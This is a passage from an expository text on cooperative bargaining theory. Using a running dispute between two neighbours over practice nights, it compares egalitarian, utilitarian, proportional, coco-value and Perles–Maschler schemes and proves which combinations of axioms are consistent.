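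The product rule must resolve both disputes in the same way, because the larger is the smaller with party 2's payoffs multiplied by ten, and under scale invariance that is only a change of unit. Nash held that comparisons between people's utilities have no meaning. Luce and Raiffa agreed that nobody had given such comparisons a rigorous meaning, but noted that people refer to them, however vaguely, in many negotiations. They thought that a theory that excludes these comparisons might sometimes be too unrealistic.

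### Equal gains, fixed proportions and the largest total

If the arbiter has a common unit, three kinds of scheme become available:

- The **egalitarian** scheme gives both parties the same gain over the disagreement point, and makes that gain as large as possible.
- A **proportional** scheme fixes two positive weights before any dispute arises and keeps the parties' gains in that ratio. Equal weights give the egalitarian scheme.
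- The **utilitarian** scheme picks the outcome with the largest sum of payoffs.

The utilitarian scheme gives party 2 the whole $100, because each dollar party 1 receives costs party 2 ten dollars. In the smaller dispute, every division adds up to $10, so the arbiter needs an extra rule to choose one, such as taking the midpoint.

On Luke and Matthew's raw numbers, giving both players equal gains over their security levels gives Luke 64.5% of the nights. If the arbiter treats 1 unit of Luke's gain as equal to 2 of Matthew's, Luke's share falls to 44%, and if 2 units of Luke's gain equal 1 of Matthew's, it rises to 80%. The utilitarian scheme gives Matthew every night.

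Kıbrıs also mentions a family of schemes, due to Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, that mix the egalitarian and utilitarian ideas by adding the two gains but giving the smaller one more weight. For Luke and Matthew, the award is equal gains if the smaller gain has more than 70% of the weight, and Matthew plays every night if it has less, so the mixture does not lead to a compromise.

Nash's scheme takes the ratio between the gains from the dispute itself, while a proportional scheme applies the same ratio to every dispute.

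### Kalai's theorem

The main argument for fixing the ratio of the parties' gains is strong monotonicity, the axiom that adding possible outcomes must never make either party worse off. No efficient and symmetric scheme can satisfy both this axiom and scale invariance, but an arbiter who can compare gains does not need scale invariance. According to Kıbrıs's statement of a result from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), the egalitarian scheme is the only one that satisfies weak efficiency, symmetry, translation invariance and strong monotonicity.

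The proof works like the one for the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme, but it moves only the zeros of the utility scales, without rescaling them. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), let (k, k) be the largest equal gains; for Luke and Matthew, k is 2.685. The small symmetric region is now the square with corners (0, 0), (k, 0), (k, k) and (0, k), and its award must be (k, k). Enlarging the square to the real region usually raises the parties' best payoffs, so individual monotonicity would not be enough. Strong monotonicity guarantees each party at least k, and if (k, k) is strongly efficient, it must be the award.

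If (k, k) is only weakly efficient, one party might still get more than k. We can rule this out by adding a point (k + δ, k + δ) to the region, where δ > 0. That point is strongly efficient, so it is the award in the enlarged region. The award in the original region therefore gives neither party more than k + δ, however small δ is, so neither gets more than k.

Strong monotonicity removes two bad incentives that remain under other schemes. A rule that stops party 2 from getting more than $50 leaves both parties' gains at $9.09, so party 1 has no reason to defend it. If Luke lends Matthew the trumpet mute, both men's gains rise from 2.69 to 3.17, so Luke has no reason to withhold it.

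The egalitarian scheme can be wasteful. Suppose party 1 can gain at most $1, party 2 can gain at most $100, and both can have their maximum at once. The scheme awards ($1, $1) and wastes $99. An arbiter can add a rule that gives party 2 the remaining $99, but the scheme then loses strong monotonicity. If new outcomes extend the region along a straight line from ($1, $100) to ($2, $0), both parties gain $1.98, down from $100 for party 2.

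Without symmetry, a similar theorem covers the whole proportional class. Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, states a version that Alvin Roth improved in 1979. With the disagreement point at zero, the proportional schemes are the only ones that satisfy five axioms:

- Multiplying both parties' payoffs by the same number multiplies the award by that number.
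- Both parties gain something.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives holds.
- Individual monotonicity holds.
- Continuity holds.

The list includes both independence, which Nash's scheme satisfies, and individual monotonicity, which Kalai and Smorodinsky's scheme satisfies instead. An arbiter can keep both axioms by weakening scale invariance, requiring only that the outcome stay the same when both parties' units change by the same factor.

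Carvalho shows that continuity follows from the other four axioms unless part of the region's edge is parallel to an axis. In that case, a scheme can switch between two ratios. For example, it might award (1, 0.8) when the region is a square with sides of length 1, but about (1, 0.5) as soon as the right-hand side leans slightly inwards. Bossert and Peters (2021), in *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem*, characterize the same class using a weaker form of a disagreement point property that Chun and Thomson used.

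Kalai also favored these schemes because a proportional scheme gives the same result whether the parties negotiate in steps or all at once, so they have no reason to argue about the agenda. Suppose Luke and Matthew first settle a small question in which each gains 1 unit, which takes them to (4.25, 3.80), and then divide the nights from there. Under equal gains, Luke still ends with 64.5% of the nights. Nash's scheme gives him 38.9% if they settle everything together, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives him 45.1%, but both give him 48.5% if they settle the small question first. Under those two schemes, Luke would therefore want to take the small question first and Matthew would not.

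### Where a common unit could come from

Comparing the two parties' gains requires a common unit. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces the split between schemes to two views of the payoffs. In Nash's scheme and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, payoffs are numbers that only represent a person's choices among lotteries. In the egalitarian, utilitarian and equal-loss schemes, they measure something concrete, such as how much each person would pay.

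Luce and Raiffa thought that money often serves as a common unit. Where it does not, the arbiter might pick two reference experiences and assume that the step from one to the other matters equally to both parties. Suppose the arbiter assumes that going from a missed dinner to a good concert matters as much to Luke as to Matthew. Each man's choices among lotteries measure that step on his own scale. If it is 4 units on Luke's scale and 8 on Matthew's, 1 of Luke's units counts for 2 of Matthew's, and equal gains over the security levels give Luke 44% of the nights. The lotteries cannot confirm that the step matters equally to both men.

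Even when there is agreement on how to compare the two parties' gains, the arbiter must still decide how to use the comparison. In Luce and Raiffa's example, a rich, selfish person and a poor person can divide $100, and each person's utility runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for the whole sum. An arbiter who decides that the $100 matters twice as much to the poor person could double that person's numbers, but would still need a rule for dividing the money.

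| Poor person's money | Poor person's gain, doubled | Rich person's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $25 | 1.46 | 0.75 | 2.21 |
| $50 | 1.80 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| $75 | 1.96 | 0.25 | 2.21 |
| $100 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Before the doubling, giving the poor person $25 had the largest total of these five divisions, and now the even split does. A utilitarian arbiter therefore gives the poor person more than before, but an egalitarian arbiter gives them less than $25, because a few dollars now count as a large gain. The egalitarian scheme equalizes what the parties gain from the agreement, regardless of how well off they were before it. Someone who wants to help the poor will probably not want that scheme, even with a comparison that favours the poor.

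### The game of relative advantage

Raiffa proposed a scheme for comparable payoffs that does not need a disagreement point. Call Luke's payoff minus Matthew's his relative advantage. In the drawing, all outcomes with the same relative advantage lie on a line at 45 degrees. Raiffa's arbiter proceeds as follows:

1. Replace each pair of payoffs by the difference between them. Luke wants the difference to be large and Matthew wants it to be small, so this is a zero-sum game.
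2. Find the value of that game, which is the difference that each man can keep from moving against him.
3. Award the efficient outcome that has this difference. If the 45-degree line meets the edge of the region at a point that is not efficient, move along the edge to the nearest efficient one.

Luce and Raiffa defended the award by considering what happens if Matthew asks for more. Luke can threaten to play his best strategy in the game of differences. Carrying out the threat may hurt both men, but it would leave Luke's relative advantage at least as large as under the award, so Matthew would lose more than Luke compared with the outcome Matthew is asking for.

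In the game that Luce and Raiffa used to argue against security levels, player 1's relative advantage is −3 if player 2 chooses left and 3 if player 2 chooses right, whatever player 1 does. The value of the relative-advantage game is −3, and the award is (1, 4). Nash's threat scheme gives the same award.

For Luke and Matthew, the differences on the raw numbers are:

| | Matthew plays | Matthew is silent |
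|---|---|---|
| Luke plays | −1 | 4 |
| Luke is silent | −6 | 1 |

Playing is best for each man whatever the other does, so the value is −1. On the efficient line the difference is 10t − 6, which equals −1 at t = ½, so Luke gets half the nights and the payoffs are (5.5, 6.5). Each man gains 4.5 over his payoff when both play, which is the outcome of their best threats, so the award gives them equal gains from that point.

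### Two units taken from the payoff table

The half share depends on the raw units, which the arbiter chose freely. Raiffa suggested fixing them by giving each man's worst outcome the value 0 and his best the value 1, which means dividing Luke's scale by 6 and Matthew's by 9. The payoffs become:

| | Matthew plays | Matthew is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays | (0, 1/9) | (1, 2/9) |
| Luke is silent | (1/2, 1) | (1/6, 0) |

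In the game of differences, both men still do best to play, and the value is −1/9. On the efficient line, the difference is 23t/18 − 1/2, where t is the fraction of nights on which Luke plays. Setting this equal to −1/9 gives t = 7/23, so Luke plays on 7 nights in 23. On the new scales, the payoffs are about 0.65 for Luke and 0.76 for Matthew.

This is close to the 36% that the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme gives Luke when it starts from the din. That scheme also measures each man's gain against his best possible gain, which is 6 for Luke and 8 for Matthew. Raiffa's unit uses 9 for Matthew because his worst outcome is silence, not the din.

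Luce and Raiffa report that Braithwaite derives his unit from the men's security levels. Each man has a cautious strategy, which guarantees his own security level, and a restraining strategy, which holds the other man to that man's security level. Luke's cautious strategy is to play one night in four, and his restraining strategy is to play nine nights in ten. Matthew's cautious strategy is to play one night in five, and his restraining strategy is to play five nights in eight.

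Braithwaite assumed that each man benefits equally when he changes from his cautious strategy to his restraining one while the other stays cautious. Luke's change raises his payoff from 3.25 to 5.46, a gain of 2.21, and Matthew's change raises his from 2.80 to 5.56, a gain of 2.76. The gains are in the ratio 4 to 5, so 4 of Luke's units are treated as equal to 5 of Matthew's. After dividing Luke's payoffs by 4 and Matthew's by 5, the game of differences has the value −0.15, and Luke gets 17 nights in 43.

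The ratio has a simpler meaning, though the assumption looks strange. If the two men tossed a coin between the two bad outcomes, the din and silence, each would average 1.5. If they tossed it between the two solos, Luke would average 5.5 and Matthew 6.5. Luke gains 4 from the change and Matthew gains 5, and Braithwaite's choice of unit makes these gains equal. He also pointed out that the outcomes the men can reach without coordinating have a parabola as their upper edge, and that his unit sets the parabola's axis at 45 degrees. He thought some people might find this symmetry an obvious standard of fairness.

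Luce and Raiffa called the choice of unit arbitrary. They meant that nobody had a conclusive argument for this unit over others, not that the award was unreasonable, and they were sure that Braithwaite would agree. The choice greatly affects Luke's share of the nights. The table gives his share when the two men's gains are equal in each unit.

| Unit | Luke's units that equal 1 of Matthew's | Starting from the din | Starting from the security levels |
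|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | 1 | 50.0% | 64.5% |
| Braithwaite's | 0.80 | 39.5% | 58.3% |
| Raiffa's | 0.67 | 30.4% | 52.8% |
| Slope of the efficient line (Nash) | 0.43 | 7.1% | 38.9% |

Nash's scheme fits in the last row because one can describe it as equal gains in a unit that depends on the slope of the efficient line. Luce and Raiffa noted how similar the schemes are. In all of them the parties play a game of threats, and the schemes differ only in which threat outcomes they treat as equivalent.

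Raiffa's unit and Braithwaite's both satisfy all of Nash's axioms, including scale invariance, except independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the arbiter had multiplied all of Luke's numbers by ten, dividing by his range would have undone the change. Because of this invariance, neither unit can show who cares more. Even if Matthew lived for jazz and Luke barely minded what he did in the evenings, their choices among lotteries could give the same table, and so the same award.

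The breach of independence is also a practical problem, because strategies that nobody would use can change the unit. Suppose Luke could smash his own piano, which would leave him at −11 whatever Matthew did and would affect Matthew exactly as Luke's silence does. Luke would never do it, since silence is always better for him. But his scale now runs from −11 to 7, so Raiffa's unit divides his gains by 18 instead of 6. Because his gains now measure a third of what they did, his share has to rise from 30% to 76%, or 13 nights in 17, to keep them equal to Matthew's.

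Luce and Raiffa imagined a defender replying that the arbiter should delete such strategies first, and a critic asking how. The obvious method is to delete any strategy that is worse for its owner than another, whatever the other party does. That rules out smashing the piano, but it also rules out real threats. A neighbour who can pay $1 to wreck a shopkeeper's trade always does better not to, yet the threat gives the neighbour power. According to Luce and Raiffa, Braithwaite's unit has the same weakness.

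### Payments in money and the coco value

If the payoffs are money and the parties can pay each other, the unit is no longer in doubt, and the schemes' awards differ much less. The efficient outcomes then form a straight line, along which each dollar one party gains is a dollar the other loses. The product rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme and the egalitarian scheme all split the gains over the disagreement point equally. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, observe that the threat-based schemes of Nash, Raiffa, Selten, and Kalai and Rosenthal therefore all give the same award, which they call the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value.

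To compute it, split each pair of payoffs into its average, which both parties share, and half the difference, which one party gains and the other loses. For Luke and Matthew, in dollars:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Average | Half of Luke's relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play | (1, 2) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Luke plays alone | (7, 3) | 5 | 2 |
| Matthew plays alone | (4, 10) | 7 | −3 |
| Neither plays | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

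The averages describe a game in which the men have the same interests, and its best outcome is worth $7 to each. The half-differences describe a zero-sum game, in which both men play and the value to Luke is −$0.50. Adding the two parts gives

coco value = (7 − 0.5, 7 + 0.5) = (6.5, 7.5).

Matthew plays every night and pays Luke $2.50. Their payoffs differ by $1, as in the game of relative advantage without payments, but each man is $1 better off than at (5.5, 6.5). The result still depends on the starting point, since an equal split from the security levels gives Luke $7.225.

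An arbiter can find the coco value by solving only a zero-sum game, for which fast methods exist, and so avoids the difficulties of finding an equilibrium of the original game.

Kalai and Kalai illustrate the value with two hot-dog vendors. Each chooses between an airport, where customers buy 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they buy 100. Vendor 1 makes $1 on each hot dog and vendor 2 makes $2. If they choose the same place, they split its customers.

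| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | (20, 40) | (40, 200) |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | (100, 80) | (50, 100) |

The vendors earn the most together, $240, when vendor 1 is at the airport and vendor 2 is at the beach. In the game of differences, both go to the beach, which puts vendor 1 $50 behind vendor 2. The coco value is therefore ($95, $145), and vendor 2 pays vendor 1 $55 to stay at the airport.

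The method also works when one party knows something the other does not. Suppose that sunny and cloudy days are equally likely, that customers buy 200 hot dogs at the beach on a sunny day and none on a cloudy one, and that only vendor 1 knows the forecast. If the vendors share the forecast, their expected total rises to $260, and the coco value becomes ($115, $145). If neither knew the weather, the average payoffs would be the same as in the table, so the forecast is worth $20 to vendor 1 and nothing to vendor 2. Kalai and Kalai's scheme for putting this into practice covers only information that both parties can check afterwards, such as the weather.

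### Axioms for the coco value

When both parties know the payoffs, Kalai and Kalai need five axioms to single out the coco value:

- **Efficiency:** The awards add up to the largest available total.
- **Shift invariance:** Adding a fixed sum to a party's payoff in every outcome adds the same sum to its award.
- **Monotonicity in actions:** Losing a strategy never raises a party's award.
- **Redundant strategies:** Removing a strategy that only duplicates a mixture of others changes nothing.
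- **Payoff dominance:** If one party's payoff is larger than the other's in every outcome, its award is at least as large.

For private information they add that knowing less never raises a party's award.

Payoff dominance is the axiom that compares the two parties. It replaces Nash's axiom about single strategies and is easier to judge. Luke and Matthew's numbers illustrate the proof. Subtracting $6.50 from all of Luke's payoffs and $7.50 from all of Matthew's makes the coco value (0, 0). By shift invariance, it is enough to show that the award in this new game must be (0, 0).

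1. Give Matthew an extra option that pays both men 0 whatever Luke does. The largest total is still 0. Matthew's award cannot fall, so Luke's cannot rise.
2. Restrict Luke to playing every night, his best strategy in the game of differences. His award cannot rise.
3. Luke now gets at least as much as Matthew in every outcome. They get −5.5 each if Matthew plays, 0.5 and −4.5 if Matthew is silent, and 0 each if Matthew uses the extra option.
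4. By payoff dominance, Luke's award is at least as large as Matthew's. (The axiom requires Luke's payoffs to be strictly larger, but adding a cent or less to them fixes this.) The awards add up to 0, so Luke's is at least 0.

Since no step raised Luke's award, it was at least 0 at the start. By the same argument, Matthew's award was also at least 0, so efficiency makes both awards 0. Without the extra option, step 4 would fail, because restricting Luke to the piano reduces the best total to −4.

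Rong and Halpern (2018), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, reach a closely related solution from a different question. They ask how much more both players can get than the best each could get if the other always played a best reply. In games with payments, the axioms for their solution differ from those for the coco value by only one axiom.

### Balanced threats

Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, derive the same award for two parties from other axioms. They write it as half the largest total, plus or minus half the value of the game of differences. Besides efficiency, they require the following:

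- **Balanced threats:** If neither party has an effective threat, both get the same award. A party has an effective threat if it can guarantee that its payoff will be larger than the other's.
- **Symmetry:** Parties with identical payoffs and interchangeable strategies get the same award.
- **Null player:** A party that always gets nothing and whose actions affect nobody is awarded nothing.
- **Additivity:** If the parties play two unrelated games at once, the awards add up.

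Under additivity, Luke and Matthew would get the same result whether they settled their noise dispute and a quarrel over a shared garden separately or together. This is reasonable when they can pay each other. Without payments, they might do better by settling both together and trading nights for flowerbeds, so the axiom would be harder to defend.

Kalai and Kalai's axioms concern what happens when a game changes, while the balanced threats axiom directly specifies when two parties deserve the same. Balanced threats is also more open to challenge because it allows only threats to justify unequal awards. An arbiter who thinks Luke deserves more for another reason, such as having moved in first, has to reject it.

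Kohlberg and Neyman prefer their value to Shapley's because it takes into account what a threat costs the party making it. Suppose player 1 chooses between payoffs of ($3, $3) and ($0, $1), and player 2 has no choice. Player 1 can guarantee $3 and player 2 only $1, so Shapley's value, which splits the gains over these security levels equally, is ($4, $2). But to hold player 2 to $1, player 1 would have to give up $3, while player 2 would lose only $2. Kohlberg and Neyman consider that threat not credible, and their value is ($3, $3).

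Luke and Matthew meet every evening, and in many disputes of this kind what the parties do today changes what they can do tomorrow. Chen, Richley and colleagues (2026) extend the value to such games in *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*. An arbiter can compute the parties' threats over the whole future at once, or apply the formula at each stage and count the later awards as part of the payoffs. The paper proves that the two methods give the same result when there are two parties, and gives a three-party example where the results differ.

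A third party also changes how much someone can gain from a threat. If one of two people can veto a project that would pay each of them $1, the veto would hurt both equally, so they still get $1 each. In Kohlberg and Neyman's model, a regulator whose approval a very large number of people need gets about a quarter of everything they produce. Two regulators who must both approve get about 42% between them, but only about 8.5% if the approval of either one is enough. If a single regulator could expect to pay a penalty of half the lost output for refusing approval without good reason, its share would fall from a quarter to a sixteenth.

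## Finding out whether a list of axioms is consistent

Every scheme computed for Luke and Matthew breaks some axiom that another scheme satisfies. An arbiter may hope that some undiscovered scheme satisfies all the axioms.

An arbiter can show that a list of axioms is consistent by finding one scheme that satisfies all of them. Showing that a list is contradictory takes a proof, because there are infinitely many schemes to rule out, but the proof can be short. The usual method is to pick a few small disputes in which the axioms allow only one award, then enlarge, rescale or mix those disputes until two requirements conflict. In the examples below, both parties get 0 if they disagree.

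### Strong efficiency and strong monotonicity

Luce and Raiffa warned that a contradictory assumption can look as plausible as a sound one. They considered the assumption that if new outcomes become available and the status quo doesn't change, the award should either stay the same or move to one of the new outcomes. If some of the new outcomes are better for both parties than the old award, the new award should be one of those.

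The first half of this assumption is independence of irrelevant alternatives in other words, and Nash's scheme satisfies it. The second half contradicts efficiency. Luce and Raiffa showed this with a drawing of three regions, to which one can add numbers:

- **A** is the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 4).
- **B** is the straight line from (0, 0) to (4, 1).
- **C** is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6), which contains both lines.

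Efficiency requires the award (1, 4) in A and (4, 1) in B. C adds outcomes to A, including some that are better for both parties than (1, 4), so party 2 must get at least 4 in C. C also adds outcomes to B, including some that are better for both than (4, 1), so party 1 must get at least 4 in C as well. The two parties' awards in C would then add up to at least 8, but no outcome in C adds up to more than 6.

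The proof uses only the requirement that neither party lose when outcomes are added, so it also shows that strong monotonicity contradicts strong efficiency. The proof still works if the parties can give up payoff, because A then becomes a rectangle whose only strongly efficient point is still (1, 4).

Weak efficiency removes the contradiction because it allows any point on the top or right-hand side of the rectangle. The equal-gains scheme awards (1, 1) in both rectangles and (3, 3) in C, so nobody loses. But in A, party 2 could receive 3 more units without reducing party 1's award.

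Kıbrıs notes that the equal-gains scheme is strongly efficient if the arbiter considers only regions whose edge has no horizontal or vertical stretch. This excludes the rectangles, but it does not make the awards much more sensible. Suppose the sides of the rectangle A lean slightly, making its corners (0, 0), (0, 4.01), (1, 4) and (1.01, 0). The equal-gains award is now strongly efficient, at about (1.007, 1.007). Compared with (1, 4), party 2 gives up almost 3 units so that party 1 can gain about 0.007.

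The three regions also show that serial dictatorship violates strong monotonicity, contrary to Kıbrıs's survey. Under this scheme, party 1 gets the most it can, and party 2 then gets the most it can given party 1's payoff. The award is (1, 4) in the rectangle A and (6, 0) in C, so party 2 drops from 4 to 0 when the region grows from A to C. A plain dictatorship, which always leaves party 2 at 0, does satisfy strong monotonicity.

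### Scale invariance and strong monotonicity

Weakening efficiency is not enough if the arbiter also wants symmetry and scale invariance. The proof takes four steps.

1. In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), symmetry and weak efficiency give the award (½, ½).
2. Doubling party 1's payoffs stretches the triangle to the corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). By scale invariance, the award becomes (1, ½).
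3. Doubling party 2's payoffs instead gives a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The outcomes that lie in both stretched triangles form a region with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (⅔, ⅔) and (0, 1). This region is symmetric, so its award is (⅔, ⅔).
4. The region in step 3 is part of the triangle in step 2. Enlarging it to that triangle only adds outcomes, but party 2's award falls from ⅔ to ½, which strong monotonicity forbids.

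Each axiom in the list is needed for the contradiction, because for each one there is a scheme that satisfies the other three.

| Axiom dropped | Scheme | Award in the region of step 3 | Award in the triangle of step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Party 1 as dictator | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Weak efficiency | Always disagree | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Scale invariance | Equal gains | (⅔, ⅔) | (⅔, ⅔) |
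| Strong monotonicity | Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky | (⅔, ⅔) | (1, ½) |

Weakening an axiom is sometimes enough to make the list consistent. Kalai and Smorodinsky's individual monotonicity, for example, allows party 2's payoff to fall here because party 1's best payoff rises from 1 to 2.

A fuller description of the dispute can also help. The thesis *Decision Analysis in Competitive and Cooperative Environments* studies disputes in which the disagreement payoffs depend on who breaks off the talks, and characterizes schemes that combine scale invariance with strong monotonicity, weak efficiency and continuity. For example, suppose party 1 gets one unit less by walking out than it would if party 2 walked out, and party 2 gets two units less by walking out than it would if party 1 did. A scheme can keep the parties' gains in the ratio of these differences, 1 to 2. If the arbiter doubles the numbers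 on party 1's scale, party 1's difference doubles too, so the ratio adjusts. Adding outcomes changes neither difference, so neither party loses.

### A third party

A list of axioms that is consistent for two parties can be contradictory for three. Goel and Krishnaswamy report such a result for efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity, and the proof is short. Suppose three people each value a concert ticket at 1, and there are two tickets. The rules reserve one ticket for the third person, and the other two may draw lots for the remaining one. Strong efficiency requires that the third person always get a ticket, since this takes nothing from the others.

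Now the organisers drop the reservation, so any two of the three can go. Everything that was possible before is still possible, and each person's best payoff is still 1. But the three are in identical positions, so symmetry and efficiency together give each a ⅔ chance of a ticket. The third person's payoff falls from 1 to ⅔, which violates even restricted monotonicity, the weak form that applies only when nobody's best payoff changes.

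### Using only the order of preferences

Ordinal invariance is stronger than scale invariance. It requires that the actual outcome stay the same if the arbiter replaces a party's numbers with any others that rank the outcomes in the same order. The arbiter could then ask each party only for a ranking, without any questions about lotteries.

For two parties, Shapley's 1969 proof leaves only dictatorship or permanent disagreement. Kıbrıs illustrates the argument with the tariff talks, in which a tariff r between 0 and 1 is worth r to the candidate country and 1 − r to the EU. Suppose we replace each candidate payoff u by u² and each EU payoff v by 1 − (1 − v)². Both changes keep larger payoffs larger, so they preserve each party's ranking.

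| Tariff | Old payoffs (candidate, EU) | New payoffs (candidate, EU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.06, 0.94) |
| 0.50 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 0.71 | (0.71, 0.29) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The new payoffs, r² and 1 − r², also add up to 1, so the payoff region is the same triangle as before. A scheme that uses only the region and the disagreement point must therefore award the same pair of payoffs. If that pair is (½, ½), the tariff is 0.50 with the old numbers and 0.71 with the new ones, although neither party's ranking has changed.

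The tariff stays the same only if the change of numbers does not alter the awarded payoffs. That requires u = u² and v = 1 − (1 − v)², so each payoff must be 0 or 1. Since (1, 1) is not available, the award must be (1, 0) or (0, 1), where one party gets everything, or (0, 0), where there is no agreement.

The proof also assumes welfarism, meaning that only payoffs count. An arbiter who can consider how the nights are divided can give Luke half of them, knowing only that each man wants more nights for himself. Changing the utility numbers would not affect that award.

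Kıbrıs notes that many ordinal schemes exist when the list of possible outcomes is finite. For example, the arbiter could pick the outcome in the middle of both parties' rankings. If Luke and Matthew can choose only among calendars that give Luke 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the nights, the middle one is 50%. But if someone adds calendars with 10% and 20%, the middle one becomes 25%, so the award depends on who wrote the list.

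With three parties the contradiction disappears. Kıbrıs describes an ordinal scheme, which he attributes to Shapley and Shubik, that moves through a series of points. For each new point, the outcome must be efficient if any one party keeps its previous payoff while the other two take their new ones. Suppose the three are dividing 1 unit, starting from (0, 0, 0). Any two of the new payoffs must then add up to 1, so each is ½. At the next step, ½ plus any two new payoffs must equal 1, so each is ¼. The payoffs continue with ⅜ and 5/16 and approach ⅓. Every step depends only on which outcomes are efficient, so changing the utility numbers does not affect the division.

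The same procedure fails for two parties. Its first step leads from the disagreement point to the pair of best payoffs, and the next step leads back to the disagreement point, so it never settles.

### Agreeing before or after a coin toss

The date of the hearing can also affect the award. Suppose a fair coin toss tomorrow will determine what two parties can share. If it lands heads, they can divide 2 units as they like. If it lands tails, party 1 can have up to 1 unit and party 2 up to ½, and both can have their maximum at once.

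If the parties wait for the coin toss, Nash's scheme gives (1, 1) after heads and (1, ½) after tails, so their expected payoffs are (1, 0.75). If they go to the arbiter today, they can agree on a plan that covers both cases, with expected payoffs that add up to at most 1.75. Nash's scheme then picks (0.875, 0.875), where the product is largest. This plan gives party 1 only 0.75 of the 2 units after heads, to offset party 1's larger payoff after tails. Party 1 therefore wants to wait, and party 2 wants to settle today.

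In *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game* (1981), Perles and Maschler pointed out that the payoffs in a bargaining problem are often expectations about uncertain events, so the region of possible payoffs changes as the uncertainty resolves. They looked for a scheme whose users would always prefer to agree at once.

Calvo and Gutiérrez (1994) set out the five axioms in *Extension of the Perles-Maschler Solution to N-Person Bargaining Games*. Four are efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a form of continuity. The fifth, superadditivity, requires that when two regions are added by summing every pair of outcomes, one from each region, each party gets at least the sum of its awards from the two regions separately. Together with scale invariance, this ensures that neither party expects to do better by waiting for a coin toss to choose between the regions.

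Exactly one scheme for two parties satisfies all five axioms. To find its award, one measures each straight stretch of the efficient edge by

√(width × height),

and picks the point with the same total on either side. Curved edges need an integral instead of a sum. The square root makes the scheme scale invariant, because doubling one party's payoffs multiplies every stretch by √2 and leaves the midpoint where it was. Rosenmüller (2003), in *The Maschler-Perles solution*, gives two simple proofs that the scheme is superadditive.

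In the coin-toss example, the edge of the region before the toss has a horizontal stretch, a sloping stretch from (0.5, 1.25) to (1.5, 0.25), and a vertical stretch. The scheme assigns zero length to the horizontal and vertical stretches, so it awards the midpoint of the slope, (1, 0.75). After the toss, it awards (1, 1) or (1, 0.5), which also average (1, 0.75).

One can also think of the scheme as a series of concessions. Each party begins by demanding its own best outcome, and the two demands move towards each other along the edge. At every moment, the ratio of a party's gain from the other's concession to the loss from its own is the same for both parties. Calvo and Gutiérrez show that this amounts to applying the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule repeatedly in tiny steps.

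Luke and Matthew's efficient line is straight, so their demands meet at its midpoint, where Luke gets 50% of the nights. The result is the same whether the arbiter starts from the security levels or from both men playing every night, because both starting points leave the whole line available. Nash's award differs greatly between the two.

Perles and Maschler's scheme satisfies neither independence nor restricted monotonicity. When the region grows in Kalai and Smorodinsky's example, the scheme's award moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (0.5, 0.85). Party 1 loses a third of its payoff, whereas under Nash's scheme party 2 loses.

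The scheme also does not extend fully to three parties, because the axioms then contradict one another, as Perles proved in *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982). Calvo and Gutiérrez extended the rule for concessions to any number of parties, but the resulting scheme cannot be superadditive in general, so some parties may again have a reason to wait.

### Myerson's theorems

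A stricter requirement, called linearity, is that the date should make no difference, so the award before a coin toss always equals the average of the two awards after it. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that an efficient scheme with this property must be utilitarian, with fixed weights on the two parties' payoffs.

For example, suppose the parties can divide 2 units after heads, as before, but after tails they can choose any point on the line from (4, 0) to (0, 1). Nash's scheme gives (1, 1) after heads and (2, ½) after tails, an average of (1.5, 0.75). But if they agreed today that party 2 takes everything after heads and party 1 takes everything after tails, their expected payoffs would be (2, 1), a third higher for each.

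The average is inefficient because the rate at which payoff can be shifted between the parties differs between the two awards. Giving party 2 one more unit takes one unit from party 1 after heads and four after tails, so both gain if party 2 gets more after heads and less after tails. Such gains disappear only if both awards maximize the same weighted sum of the two parties' payoffs. For the average to be efficient whatever disputes the coin decides between, every award must maximize that same weighted sum, which makes the scheme utilitarian.

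The way an arbiter breaks ties can determine whether the award changes after the coin toss. In the coin-toss example with the rectangle, all the divisions after heads have the same total. If the arbiter always picks the midpoint of the tied outcomes, the award is (1, 0.75) before and after the toss. If the arbiter picks the tied outcome with equal payoffs, the award is (0.875, 0.875) before the toss and (1, 0.75) after it. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) worked out exactly which ways of breaking ties make a two-party utilitarian rule linear.

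Myerson's other theorem replaces linearity with concavity, which requires only that neither party do worse by agreeing before the toss. A scheme that is also efficient and satisfies independence must be either utilitarian or egalitarian, with weights that do not depend on the dispute. The following table compares five schemes in the rectangle example.

| Scheme | Agree before the toss | Agree after it | Who would wait |
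|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.875, 0.875) | (1, 0.75) | party 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.95, 0.80) | (1, 0.75) | party 1 |
| Equal gains | (0.875, 0.875) | (0.75, 0.75) | nobody |
| Largest total, with midpoints for ties | (1, 0.75) | (1, 0.75) | nobody |
| Perles–Maschler | (1, 0.75) | (1, 0.75) | nobody |

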